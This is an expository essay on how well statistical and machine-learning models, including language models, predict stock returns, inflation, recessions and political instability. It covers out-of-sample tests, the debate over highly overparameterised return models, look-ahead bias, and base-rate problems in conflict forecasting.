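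An R² that would be poor for a weather forecast can therefore be good for a financial one. But an R² that small is hard to tell from zero, because the market as a whole has produced only about 1,200 monthly returns since 1926.

Individual stocks supply far more data. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu, covered nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016. Each forecast could use 920 inputs, built from 94 company characteristics, the company's industry and the state of the economy. They reserved the last 30 years for testing. They calculated R² against a forecast of zero instead of the stock's past average return, which is so noisy that even a poor forecast can beat it.

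| Model | Monthly out-of-sample R², % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all inputs | −3.46 |
| Ordinary regression on three inputs | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.33 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.33 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.40 |
| Neural network, five hidden layers | 0.36 |

Machine learning models achieved more than twice the R² of the three-input regression, but adding layers beyond the third didn't help. The networks were all tiny by later standards; Kelly puts their size at over 30,000 parameters.

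A strategy that used a neural network's return forecasts to buy the top 10% of stocks and bet against the bottom 10% had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35. The forecasts had an R² below 0.5%, but the strategy still did well because it made hundreds of bets a month and many of the errors cancelled out. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker (2023) later found that such strategies profited largely from stocks that are difficult to trade. Excluding very small or financially distressed companies reduced the profits considerably, and trading costs reduced them further. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that predictability should survive where it is expensive to exploit.

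### Twelve thousand features from twelve months

Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) then made a much stronger claim about size in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They argued that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. Statistics textbooks usually warn against such models. In his slide presentation *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) advised using "the largest P you can compute", where $P$ is the number of parameters.

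Malamud and colleagues forecast the American market's monthly return from 1926 to 2020. They started with 15 familiar predictors, mostly from Welch and Goyal, and turned them into as many as 12,000 "random Fourier features". Each feature is a randomly weighted sum of the predictors, passed through a sine or cosine function. The model learned how much weight to give each feature from only the previous 12 months of data. They tested a strategy that bought more of the market when the forecast was higher, and its average return rose with the number of features. For the largest models, they report an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and a return beyond what market exposure explained, with a t-statistic of 2.9. A t-statistic above about 2 is usually taken to mean that a result is unlikely to be luck.

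When a model has exactly as many features as months of training data, normally only one set of coefficients fits the data perfectly, and those coefficients may be very large. With 12,000 features, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, and the method uses the one with the smallest coefficients, which makes the forecasts less volatile. Many versions also use ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients.

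Calmer forecasts can be more accurate without containing any knowledge of the future. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, explain this with a formula for a model trained on pure noise. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the model has $P$ features and $T$ observations with $P$ greater than $T$, its expected squared error exceeds the variance of the noise, $\sigma^2$, by about

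$$\frac{\sigma^2}{P/T-1}.$$

With 18 features and 12 months of data, the excess error is twice the noise variance. With 12,000 features, it is about a thousandth of the noise variance. The larger model looks far better only because the noise barely affects its forecasts. Improvement with size is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the model also beats a forecast that ignores the predictors.

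*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) explains how the 12,000-feature model makes its forecasts. When a regression has more features than observations and fits the observations exactly, its forecast is a weighted sum of the past returns in its training data. The weights depend on how closely the predictors in each past month resemble today's. Most of the 15 predictors change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one. The model therefore forecasts that the market's recent direction will continue, and trading on that forecast is called a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, no past month is very similar, so the model takes smaller positions.

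Nagel imitated this with a rule that needs no learning. It weights the past 12 monthly returns, with weights falling evenly from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest, then bets less when the predictors have been volatile. He compared the strategies by information ratio, which is like a Sharpe ratio but counts only the returns that market exposure does not explain. The 12,000-feature model scored 0.255 and the simple rule 0.388. Once he accounted for the simple rule, about two-thirds of the large model's extra return disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

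Nagel's most telling test used altered returns in which gains tended to be followed by losses. A model that learned from its data should have stopped betting on momentum, but the large model kept doing so and lost money. Nagel also removed most of the useful information from the predictors while preserving their volatility and how slowly they moved, and the large model did nearly as well. Almost all of its historical gains came before the 1970s, and they seem to have been due to luck, because momentum happened to work in those decades.

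Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different tests. They gave the 12,000-feature model an intercept so that it could predict the average return. Measured against the average of the previous 12 months, its R² was between −0.02 and zero. When they used past data to choose the penalty on large coefficients, the highest available value was chosen in 48% of months, which in effect removed the features from the model. When they gave the model blocks of predictors from randomly chosen periods, about two-thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original. Elmore and Strauss (2025) likewise found that heavily penalised forecasts had a 97.5% correlation with the plain 12-month average.

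Aaron Brown (2025) reports in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* that at least six papers had challenged the result by August 2025. Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that these challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, the number of its parameters, from its effective complexity, which also depends on how much the model shrinks those parameters. One critic, Daniel Buncic, had found that larger models lost their advantage if he averaged the forecasts from many random sets of features before scoring them. Malamud and Kelly answer that an average of many small models is effectively a large model.

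That is a good answer to Buncic, and Nagel's argument doesn't refute the theorem that larger models can find more when there is a signal and enough data. But the answer doesn't explain why the model kept betting on momentum after Nagel reversed the pattern in returns. I think the critics are right about the 12-month experiment. AQR, the investment firm where Kelly works, describes the improvements from such models as "real but modest".

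### Is there more to find?

Kelly and Malamud have also argued that a poor forecasting record does not prove that returns are unpredictable. With so few months of data, even a good model fits a lot of noise, which lowers its score. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, estimate how much. From the predictors alone, they calculate a number $L$ that measures how strongly a model's forecasts react to noise in its training data. If returns were pure noise, the model's R² would be about $-L$, so a better score suggests that it has found something. Their lower bound on the R² of a forecaster who knew the true relationship is

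$$\frac{R^2_{\text{measured}}+L}{1+L}.$$

For example, a model with an R² of −5% and an $L$ of 0.35 implies a true R² of at least 22%. For the American stock market, Chen and colleagues' own models had negative R² values, but their bound implied that at least 20% of the variation was predictable. They estimated that the best existing models had a monthly R² of 1–2%.

If the 20% figure were a monthly R², Campbell and Thompson's formula implies that an investor who knew the relationship could earn about 22 times as much as one who didn't. Competition might not have removed this opportunity, because traders have the same short history to learn from. But the proof assumes that the noise in returns is equally large at all times and unrelated to the predictors. Volatility forecasts work because real markets violate this assumption, so the 20% figure could be far from the true value. The paper discloses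 that Kelly works for AQR and Malamud advises it. The firm has a commercial interest in the answer.

If Chen and colleagues are right, most of the recoverable error in market forecasts comes from differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones, not from missing information about the present. A larger model could not remove this error without more months of data, which take time to accumulate.

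Data from old months may also stop being useful if the relation between predictors and returns changes after training. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) studies this case and finds that when the signal weakens, the distortion in a model's accuracy grows with its number of features. The model can usually still beat a forecast of zero if the penalty on large coefficients is high enough, and the paper derives the minimum penalty. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2025) used 600 features on 12-month windows and found that the results varied considerably between periods.

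### Larger models of many stocks

Researchers have more reason to use large models when they forecast thousands of stocks at once. Nagel applies part of his criticism to these models, at least when they use 12-month windows, but accepts that they may learn from a shorter history because their data vary across companies as well as over time.

Kelly describes models that combine 130 characteristics of American companies into thousands of factors, where economists have traditionally used about five. He reports that they performed roughly twice as well out of sample as standard models, and argues that stocks too small to trade do not explain the gain. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) reports that the benefit comes from searching a larger space of possible factors and then keeping only a few.

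*Artificial Intelligence Asset Pricing Models* (2025), by Kelly, Boris Kuznetsov, Malamud and Teng Andrea Xu, used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, which can use information about one company when assessing another. The transformer left much less of the variation in average returns unexplained than earlier machine-learning models had. This result concerns average returns and portfolios over decades, and it does not mean that the model can predict which way a given share will move next month.

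Other researchers have tested whether models pretrained on huge collections of time series, such as electricity use, web traffic and retail sales, can also predict markets. Eghbal Rahimikia, Hao Ni and Weiguan Wang (2025) tried several on daily stock returns around the world. The pretrained models performed poorly, even after further training on returns. Similar models trained from scratch on financial data did substantially better, and improved further with more financial data. Pretraining on other kinds of time series seems to help little with predicting returns, perhaps because traders have already removed the simple trends and cycles that models learn from such data.

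### What happens after publication

If traders remove predictable returns, a pattern should weaken after an academic paper describes it. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied portfolios based on 97 published predictors of American stock returns. Compared with the years covered by the original study, a portfolio's return was on average 26% lower between the end of the study's data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. For a strategy that earned 1% a month in the original data, those declines would mean earning 0.74% a month before publication and 0.42% afterwards.

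In the second period, few traders knew about the patterns, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on how much the original studies had exaggerated the patterns by searching through noise. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to people trading on the research. Returns fell less for portfolios of stocks that were risky or hard to trade, much as Avramov and colleagues found for neural networks.

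Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller (2020) studied 241 predictors in 39 countries and found that returns reliably declined after publication only in the United States. Traders elsewhere may have ignored the research or found it too expensive to use. Either way, a relationship that a model learns from old American data will probably earn less than it did in that data, even if the researchers tested the model honestly.

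### Language models that remember the market

Language models can read news and company reports, which contain information that tables of prices and accounts leave out. But tests on old news have the same look-ahead bias as simulations of past societies.

Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa (2024) gave a language model transcripts of companies' discussions with investors from the autumn of 2019 and asked it to predict future risks. Some of its answers mentioned Covid-19. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu (2025) found that language models could recall exact past values of economic and financial data. Telling a model to use only information from before a certain date did not prevent this. Removing names and dates didn't reliably work either, because models could often identify the company and period from the remaining text.

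Look-ahead bias doesn't always inflate results. Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin (2023) replaced company names in news headlines with neutral labels and found that trading performance improved, even on news from the model's training period. They concluded that the model's general knowledge of well-known companies had interfered with its assessment of the news. Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu (2025) avoided the bias by training a series of language models, each only on text published before a given date. When they used these models to predict next-day returns from news, the Sharpe ratios were similar to those of a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that look-ahead bias was modest in that task. The bias is probably worse for predictions of events months ahead, because later articles in the model's training data are more likely to contain the answer.

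In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, later updated), Lopez-Lira and Tang tested language models only on headlines about American companies published after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 correctly judged the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, but prices moved too quickly for anyone to trade on that reaction. Its scores also predicted some further movement, mainly for small companies and bad news. Larger models generally did better, which is some of the clearest evidence that size helps predict returns. But profits from trading on the scores declined as more people adopted language models. Grossman and Stiglitz's model implies such a decline when information becomes cheaper.

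More ambitious trading systems have a weaker record. Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues (2025) found that many had been tested on only a few stocks over short periods. When they tested such systems on more than 100 stocks over two decades, most of the reported advantage disappeared. The systems took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell. This happened even though the test included years covered by the models' training data, which could have helped them.

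Live trading rules out look-ahead bias. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. When the contest ended about two weeks later, two had made money and four had lost a large part of their stake. Haofei Yu, Fenghai Li and Jiaxuan You (2025) tested 21 language models over 50 days and found that the models people rated most highly in general conversation were not reliably better at trading.

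AI developers have released much stronger models since then, but the main weakness of these contests is that they are too short. The t-statistic of a strategy's average return is roughly its annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, better than the stock market's long-run average, would need about 16 years of live trading to reach a t-statistic of 2. Even the Sharpe ratio of 1.35 that Gu, Kelly and Xiu reported would take more than two years to confirm, and developers replace most language models sooner than that.

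## How well do learned models predict inflation, growth and recessions?

Forecasts of the economy are better than forecasts of share prices, but mostly over the next few months. Over a year or more, economists' models have often been less accurate than very simple rules. Nobody can buy or sell next year's economic growth, so traders don't compete away what is predictable about it. The poor long-range forecasts therefore suggest that competition isn't the main obstacle to prediction.

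### Repeating today's exchange rate

By the late 1970s, economists had several theories that seemed to explain exchange rates. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three of them on the dollar's value against the German mark, the pound, the yen and an average of currencies. The theories used money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and trade balances. Meese and Rogoff fitted each model to monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast the exchange rate up to twelve months ahead. They then repeatedly added a month of data, refitted the model and forecast again, continuing to June 1981. They compared these forecasts with those of a random walk, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is today.

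The models almost never beat the random walk, which predicts that the exchange rate will stay at today's level, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of inputs such as interest rates and incomes. Errors in forecasting those inputs therefore can't explain the result. Meese and Rogoff suggested that the models had too little data, that the oil shocks had changed the relationships the models relied on, or that the models left out something important, such as changes in expectations. The random walk was also a poor forecast, with a typical error for the yen of 3.7% one month ahead and 18.3% twelve months ahead.

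Later research weakened the result without overturning it. Meese and Rogoff's follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), reports that models of the dollar did "somewhat less badly" in the Reagan years. Yu-chin Chen and Kenneth Rogoff found in 2003 that world commodity prices helped explain the values of the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand dollars, even out of sample. Barbara Rossi concluded in a 2013 survey that forecasting success depended on the predictor, currency, horizon and period.

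### Repeating last year's inflation

Many inflation forecasts rely on the Phillips curve, the tendency of prices to rise faster when unemployment is low. *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compared 15 years of such forecasts with the assumption that inflation would be the same over the next year as over the last one. A textbook Phillips curve, two more elaborate models and the Federal Reserve's forecasts were all no more accurate than this assumption. They were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

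The result depends on the period. In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2007) found that their Phillips curve forecasts of inflation a year ahead had a typical error of about 1.8 percentage points from 1970 to 1983, an out-of-sample R² of 17% measured against Atkeson and Ohanian's rule. From 1984 to 2004, the typical error fell to 0.75 points, but the R² fell to −66%. Inflation had become much steadier, so both methods improved, but the simple rule improved more. These estimates are imprecise, though the forecasts got worse relative to the rule with every measure of economic activity Stock and Watson tried.

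They explained the change by splitting inflation into a lasting trend and temporary noise. If $\pi_t$ is inflation in the latest quarter, the best forecast from past inflation alone is

$$(1-\theta)\left(\pi_t+\theta\,\pi_{t-1}+\theta^2\pi_{t-2}+\dots\right),$$

where $\theta$ is close to 0 if most changes in inflation last and close to 1 if most of them fade. Stock and Watson estimated it at about 0.25 in the 1970s and 0.65 after 1984. Suppose inflation has been 2% for years and jumps to 6% in one quarter. The forecast for the next quarter should then be 5% with the 1970s value but only 3.4% with the later one. Stock and Watson warned that the process could change again and recommended models that keep re-estimating it.

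The FRBSF Economic Letter (2002), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, lists reasons why unemployment stopped helping to predict inflation: changes in the workforce, in productivity and in monetary policy, which alters what people expect (the Lucas critique). A central bank can also hide the relation between unemployment and inflation by acting on it. If it raised interest rates by exactly the right amount whenever low unemployment threatened to push up prices, inflation would stay on target and unemployment would appear to have no effect. A model trained on those years would predict inflation poorly in a year when the bank reacted too late.

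### Five recessions out of 153

Professional forecasters combine models with judgement, but they have a poor record of predicting recessions. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases. They counted a recession as foreseen if the average private forecast was for output to fall.

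| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years | Average error in recession years, points of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | −5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | −4.82 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | −2.01 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | −0.41 |

Forecasters foresaw about 3% of recessions nine months before the recession year began. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) foresaw six, which was hardly better. Most of the later successes came from recognising a recession that had already started. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a separate count, in which the IMF was projecting 111 slumps by the spring of the year they occurred, fewer than a quarter of the true number.

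These counts make forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. Suppose a forecaster correctly sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. Her best single forecast is growth of 1.2%, so she would miss every such recession even though her probabilities were right.

But forecasters also revised their numbers too slowly. An and colleagues found that one downward revision tended to follow another, which would not happen if each forecast already used all the available information. Forecasters underestimated booms in much the same way, which An and colleagues took as some evidence that forecasters lacked information or adequate models, and were not merely afraid of embarrassing false alarms.

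Forecasting a probability avoids the problem with single-number forecasts. Since the 1990s, economists have estimated the chance of an American recession a year ahead with a small regression on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. In May 2023, the New York Fed's version gave about a 70% chance of a recession a year later, and no recession followed. One miss is little evidence against the model, and only seven American recessions began between 1970 and 2020, which is too few to check such a model's calibration with much confidence.

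### What machine learning added

In 2021, Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues published some of the best evidence that machine learning could beat the simple rules for forecasting inflation. They used more than 100 monthly series on the American economy to train random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data. For 1990 to 2015, the forests' mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the simple rules, so their typical error was up to about 16% lower.

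In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) varied one feature of these methods at a time and found that the main benefit came from allowing nonlinear relations. For example, a fall in house prices may do little harm until many owners owe more than their homes are worth. The gains were largest in times of uncertainty, financial stress and falling house prices. The review *Predictive economics* (2025) reports that older factor models, which summarise many series by a few common movements, remained effective.

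Researchers have since tested pretrained time-series models on economic data too. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024, updated August 2026) compares forecasts of 120 monthly American series from 1985 to 2019. It divides each model's typical error by that of an AR(1) model, so a ratio below 1 means the model beat simple extrapolation. The comparison includes a Bayesian VAR, whose coefficients stay close to simple values unless the data strongly support others.

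| Model (median ratio across 120 series) | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Bayesian regression trees | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.011 | 1.023 |
| TimesFM (Google, pretrained) | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 |
| Chronos (Amazon, pretrained) | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 |
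| Chronos-2 (Amazon, pretrained) | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 |

The best model, Chronos-2, reduced the typical error of an AR(1) model by about 6% three months ahead and 2% a year ahead. The 12-month result is more discouraging than it looks, because the AR(1) forecast is usually practically the long-run average by then. In the median series, about 52% of any departure from the average carries over to the next month, and less than a thousandth remains after twelve months. For a typical series, then, hardly any method could predict a month one year away better than the average does.

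The models were also more likely to do badly on the same series at longer horizons. The correlation between the Bayesian VAR's failures and TimesFM's was almost zero (0.07) one month ahead but 0.59 six months ahead. Since the methods are so different, they may have failed on the same series because the data contained too little information to forecast those series well, although the methods could also share a weakness.

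Even the small gains are doubtful because of look-ahead bias. Several of the pretrained models had trained on the series they were supposed to forecast. When Carriero and colleagues gave the older models a similar advantage by fitting them to data up to 2022, the older models clearly beat the pretrained ones. The comparison is not exact, since the older models were fitted directly to those 120 series. Still, look-ahead bias might explain why TimesFM did so well on housing. Its typical error there was 45% lower than the AR(1) model's a year ahead, mostly because it predicted the collapse of 2007–09, which happened long before Google trained it.

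Carriero and colleagues interpret Chronos-2's improvement over Chronos as real progress. That is plausible, but the tests stop in 2019, so they can't rule out that Chronos-2 did better only because its training data included more of the test data. Exchange rates and interest rates were still among the hardest series to forecast, and most models did worse on them than the AR(1) benchmark at every horizon.

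### Estimating the present quarter

The American government publishes its first estimate of growth for January to March only in late April. Nowcasting, which means estimating such a figure before its release, is much easier than forecasting next year's growth, because by April the government has published most of the quarter's figures for jobs, shop sales and factory output.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 16 American indicators for November 2025 to March 2026. Each model searched the web and gave a new estimate every hour until the official release, which ruled out look-ahead bias. The study compared their estimates with Bloomberg's consensus, the median estimate of professional forecasters surveyed in the last week before a release.

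The main score measures how well a model's disagreements with the consensus would have predicted the stock market's reaction to each release. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 matches the consensus. GPT-5 scored 0.004, about the same as the consensus. The other three models scored below zero, though two still beat a standard statistical extrapolation. As a group, the language models did better than the consensus on production and housing but worse on inflation and spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

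GPT-5's estimates of US inflation for March 2026 show how a nowcast uses new information. Its estimate of the annual rate stayed near 2.7% in early April, then jumped to about 3% on April 8. That day, an official report showed an unexpectedly large fall in petrol inventories, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that mentioned inflation risks. The official figure, published two days later, was 3.3%.

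Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly bets on the indicators. Three of the four language models earned more on growth than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed's nowcast earned more than all four. This evidence is weaker than the number of bets suggests, because all 1,423 bets that GPT-5 placed on growth in one period depended on a single published number.

In July and August 2026, researchers tested a team of agents that included an independent checker. The team scored 0.020, while a single agent using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored −0.080. The team was right more often about whether a figure would come in above or below the consensus (54% of the time, against 38%). It also stayed much closer to the consensus, so its mistakes lowered its score less. Newer language models may do better, but a few months of data releases are too few to separate small differences in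 skill from luck.

Testing forecasts a year or more ahead in real time takes years. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, instead tested GPT-4o on past rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, having it play more than 2,000 forecasters with different backgrounds. The simulated panel was about as accurate as the real one. The invented backgrounds did not improve accuracy, presumably because one model produced all the forecasts. Most of the rounds predated the end of GPT-4o's training data, which may have included the outcomes, so only the latest rounds were a fair test.

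### The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022

American inflation had been close to 2% for most of three decades when it rose to a 40-year high. Every three months, Federal Reserve policymakers publish projections of inflation over the year to the fourth quarter. Their median projections changed as follows.

| Date of projection | Inflation in 2021, % | Inflation in 2022, % |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
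| March 2021 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| June 2021 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| September 2021 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| December 2021 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Outcome, depending on data revisions | 5.5 to 6 | 5.5 to 6 |

During 2021, policymakers raised their estimate of that year's inflation by 3.5 percentage points as the data came in, but raised their forecast for 2022 by only 0.7. They saw that inflation was high but kept expecting it to fall. Each policymaker's projection assumes that the Federal Reserve will set interest rates appropriately, which pulls the projections towards the 2% target. But private forecasters, who don't have to assume this, made much the same mistake.

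Atkeson and Ohanian's rule missed the 2021 surge by even more than policymakers did, because inflation had been a little over 1% in 2020. The rule was almost exactly right for 2022, because inflation stayed about as high as in 2021. It failed badly for 2023, when inflation fell to just under 3%, close to the 3.1% policymakers had projected. Stock and Watson's formula helps explain policymakers' error for 2022. Forecasters had learned from decades in which jumps in inflation faded, and this one lasted longer.

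The forecasts were wrong partly because nobody knew in December 2020 that Congress would pass a $1.9 trillion stimulus in March 2021, that a shortage of computer chips would help raise used-car prices by 45% in the year to June 2021, or that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023) attributed most of the early surge in inflation to energy prices, food prices and shortages of particular goods, and concluded that the tight labour market became important later.

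The evidence from Europe is similar. In December 2021, the European Central Bank projected inflation of 3.2% for 2022, but it turned out to be 8.4%. In 2022, the bank's staff traced most of their recent errors to wrong assumptions about energy prices. Unlike in Meese and Rogoff's test, knowing the later values of the inputs would have helped a great deal.

Missing information was only part of the problem. Policymakers knew about the stimulus when they made their March 2021 projections, but raised their inflation forecast for the year by only 0.6 percentage points. Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson (2023) argue that inflation responds much more strongly to the labour market when vacancies outnumber people looking for work. By early 2022 there were nearly two vacancies for every unemployed American. A model fitted to data from the previous three decades would have had few months with such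 a shortage of workers to learn from. If it relied on unemployment, which was still about 6% in the spring of 2021, it would have predicted little pressure on prices.

Economists still disagree about how much each explanation contributed. If the relation was nonlinear, a better model might have predicted more of the surge from data available at the time. Philippe Goulet Coulombe later built a neural network that combines many indicators of how stretched the economy is, and it captures the 2021 rise in inflation. But he published it in 2022, when he already knew that inflation had risen.

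Tests of pretrained models on the surge have the same weakness. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici (2024) asked Google's language model PaLM for inflation forecasts for 2019 to 2023. In most years, its errors were smaller than those of professional forecasters, but its training data covered much of that period. Carriero and colleagues found that pretrained time-series models did relatively well from 2020 to 2022, but they also warn that the models' training data may have included those years.

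## How well do learned models predict wars, elections and court decisions?

Civil wars start so rarely that forecasters may wait years for one, whereas economists can check their inflation forecasts against new figures every month. Most of the data describe countries where no war started, so a model can learn little about wars from them. A model can also have high overall accuracy even if most of the wars it predicts don't happen, because it is right about the many countries that stay at peace.

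### Four variables and a warning list

The best-known model of this kind came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counted civil wars, sudden losses of democracy, collapses of central government, and mass killings by governments. It found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. An episode began in 1.9% of the about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year).

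The model forecasts instability two years ahead from four variables: the type of government, infant mortality relative to the world average, whether at least four neighbouring countries have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates severely against a minority. Type of government mattered most. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, in which polarised blocs compete for power and refuse to compromise. Its odds of instability were more than 30 times those of an otherwise similar full autocracy.

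Income, ethnic diversity, inequality and oil exports added nothing significant to the four variables, and neural networks did not predict substantially better than a simple regression. Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need many more variables and complicated interactions between them. The data included only 117 usable onsets, which may be too few for a more flexible model to show an advantage.

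To build the model, Goldstone and colleagues compared the 117 onsets of instability with 351 stable country-years from the same regions and years. The model classified slightly more than 80% of each group correctly. Of the country-years it ranked in the riskiest tenth of this sample, 87% had an onset two years later. But a quarter of the sample were onsets, compared with less than 2% of all country-years. When they ranked all eligible countries for each year from 1995 to 2004, only 14 of the roughly 125 country-years in the riskiest tenth (11%) had an onset.

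### Why an accurate model raises mostly false alarms

Suppose instability begins in 1% of countries each year, and a model is right about 80% of the unstable countries and 80% of the stable ones. Out of 10,000 country-years, 100 have an onset, and the model flags 80 of them. It also flags 20% of the 9,900 stable country-years, which is 1,980. That is about 25 false alarms for each correct warning. In general, if a share $b$ of cases have an onset and the model is right about a share $s$ of onsets and a share $c$ of stable cases, the chance that a flagged country has an onset is

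$$\frac{sb}{sb+(1-c)(1-b)}.$$

In the example, 3.9% of warnings are correct. A warning is still informative, because it raises the chance of instability from 1%, but many people who hear that a model is "80% accurate" will assume that 80% of its warnings are correct. A forecaster who never predicts instability would be 99% accurate.

The test for 1995 to 2004 had a similar result. Goldstone and colleagues treated the riskiest fifth of countries each year as a warning list.

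| Country-years, 1995–2004 | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| On the warning list | 18 | 233 |
| Not on the list | 3 | 992 |

The model flagged 18 of 21 onsets of instability, with 13 false alarms for each onset it flagged. A flagged country had a 7.2% chance of instability, compared with 0.3% for the others. That difference is useful to an aid agency deciding where to send analysts. But forecasting exactly these two probabilities would have improved on the base rate's Brier score by only 4.6%, because instability was unlikely in any given year even in flagged countries.

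Some of the countries counted as false alarms became unstable later. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth have an onset of instability within five years, and nearly 70% do within ten. The model seems better at identifying fragile countries than at predicting when they will break down.

The test also had a weakness. Goldstone and colleagues estimated each year's coefficients using only earlier data, but they chose the model's four variables using data up to 2003, so they already knew that these variables worked well in most of the test period.

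*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later tested the model on other periods. The model predicted best from 1995 to 2004, the years of the original test, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies that the model had rated as fairly safe, did not fully explain the decline. Two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, had similar problems.

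Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, which would be distribution shift. The choice of the four variables could also explain part of the drop, since a model usually does worse on data that wasn't used to design it. Refitting the model as conditions change would address distribution shift, but avoiding the selection problem requires testing the model from the start on data that wasn't used to choose the variables.

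### Forecasting deaths month by month

Newer models predict how many people will die in fighting, which gives them far more outcomes to learn from. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run one of the main systems, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). It publishes monthly forecasts for countries and for squares of land about 55 km across. Its organisers have held two competitions in which researchers forecast the future from the same data.

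In the first competition, 15 teams predicted changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. On common measures of accuracy, most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that a combination of all the models was significantly more accurate than the average model. This is weaker evidence of collective wisdom than it seems, because the squared error of an averaged forecast can never be larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts.

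For the second competition, 13 teams forecast deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, explain that each team had to give a whole range of possible death tolls with their probabilities. The main score extends the Brier score to such forecasts. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of at most $x$ deaths, and $y$ people die, the score is

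$$\int_0^\infty \left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\right)^2 dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]$ is 1 if $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A model that gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths scores 1.01 if nobody dies and 81.81 if 101 people do. A forecast of a single number scores its distance from the truth.

Hegre and colleagues tested several simple forecasts on earlier years as benchmarks for the teams to beat. The forecasts' average scores at country level were as follows.

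| Simple forecast | 2018–2023 | 2022 only | 2023 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 120.97 | 53.54 |
| About the same as the latest month | 158.16 | 131.02 | 678.96 |
| Any of the country's past 12 months, equally likely | 49.36 | 124.00 | 50.36 |
| Any month in any country in the past 20 years | 56.17 | 120.25 | 52.72 |

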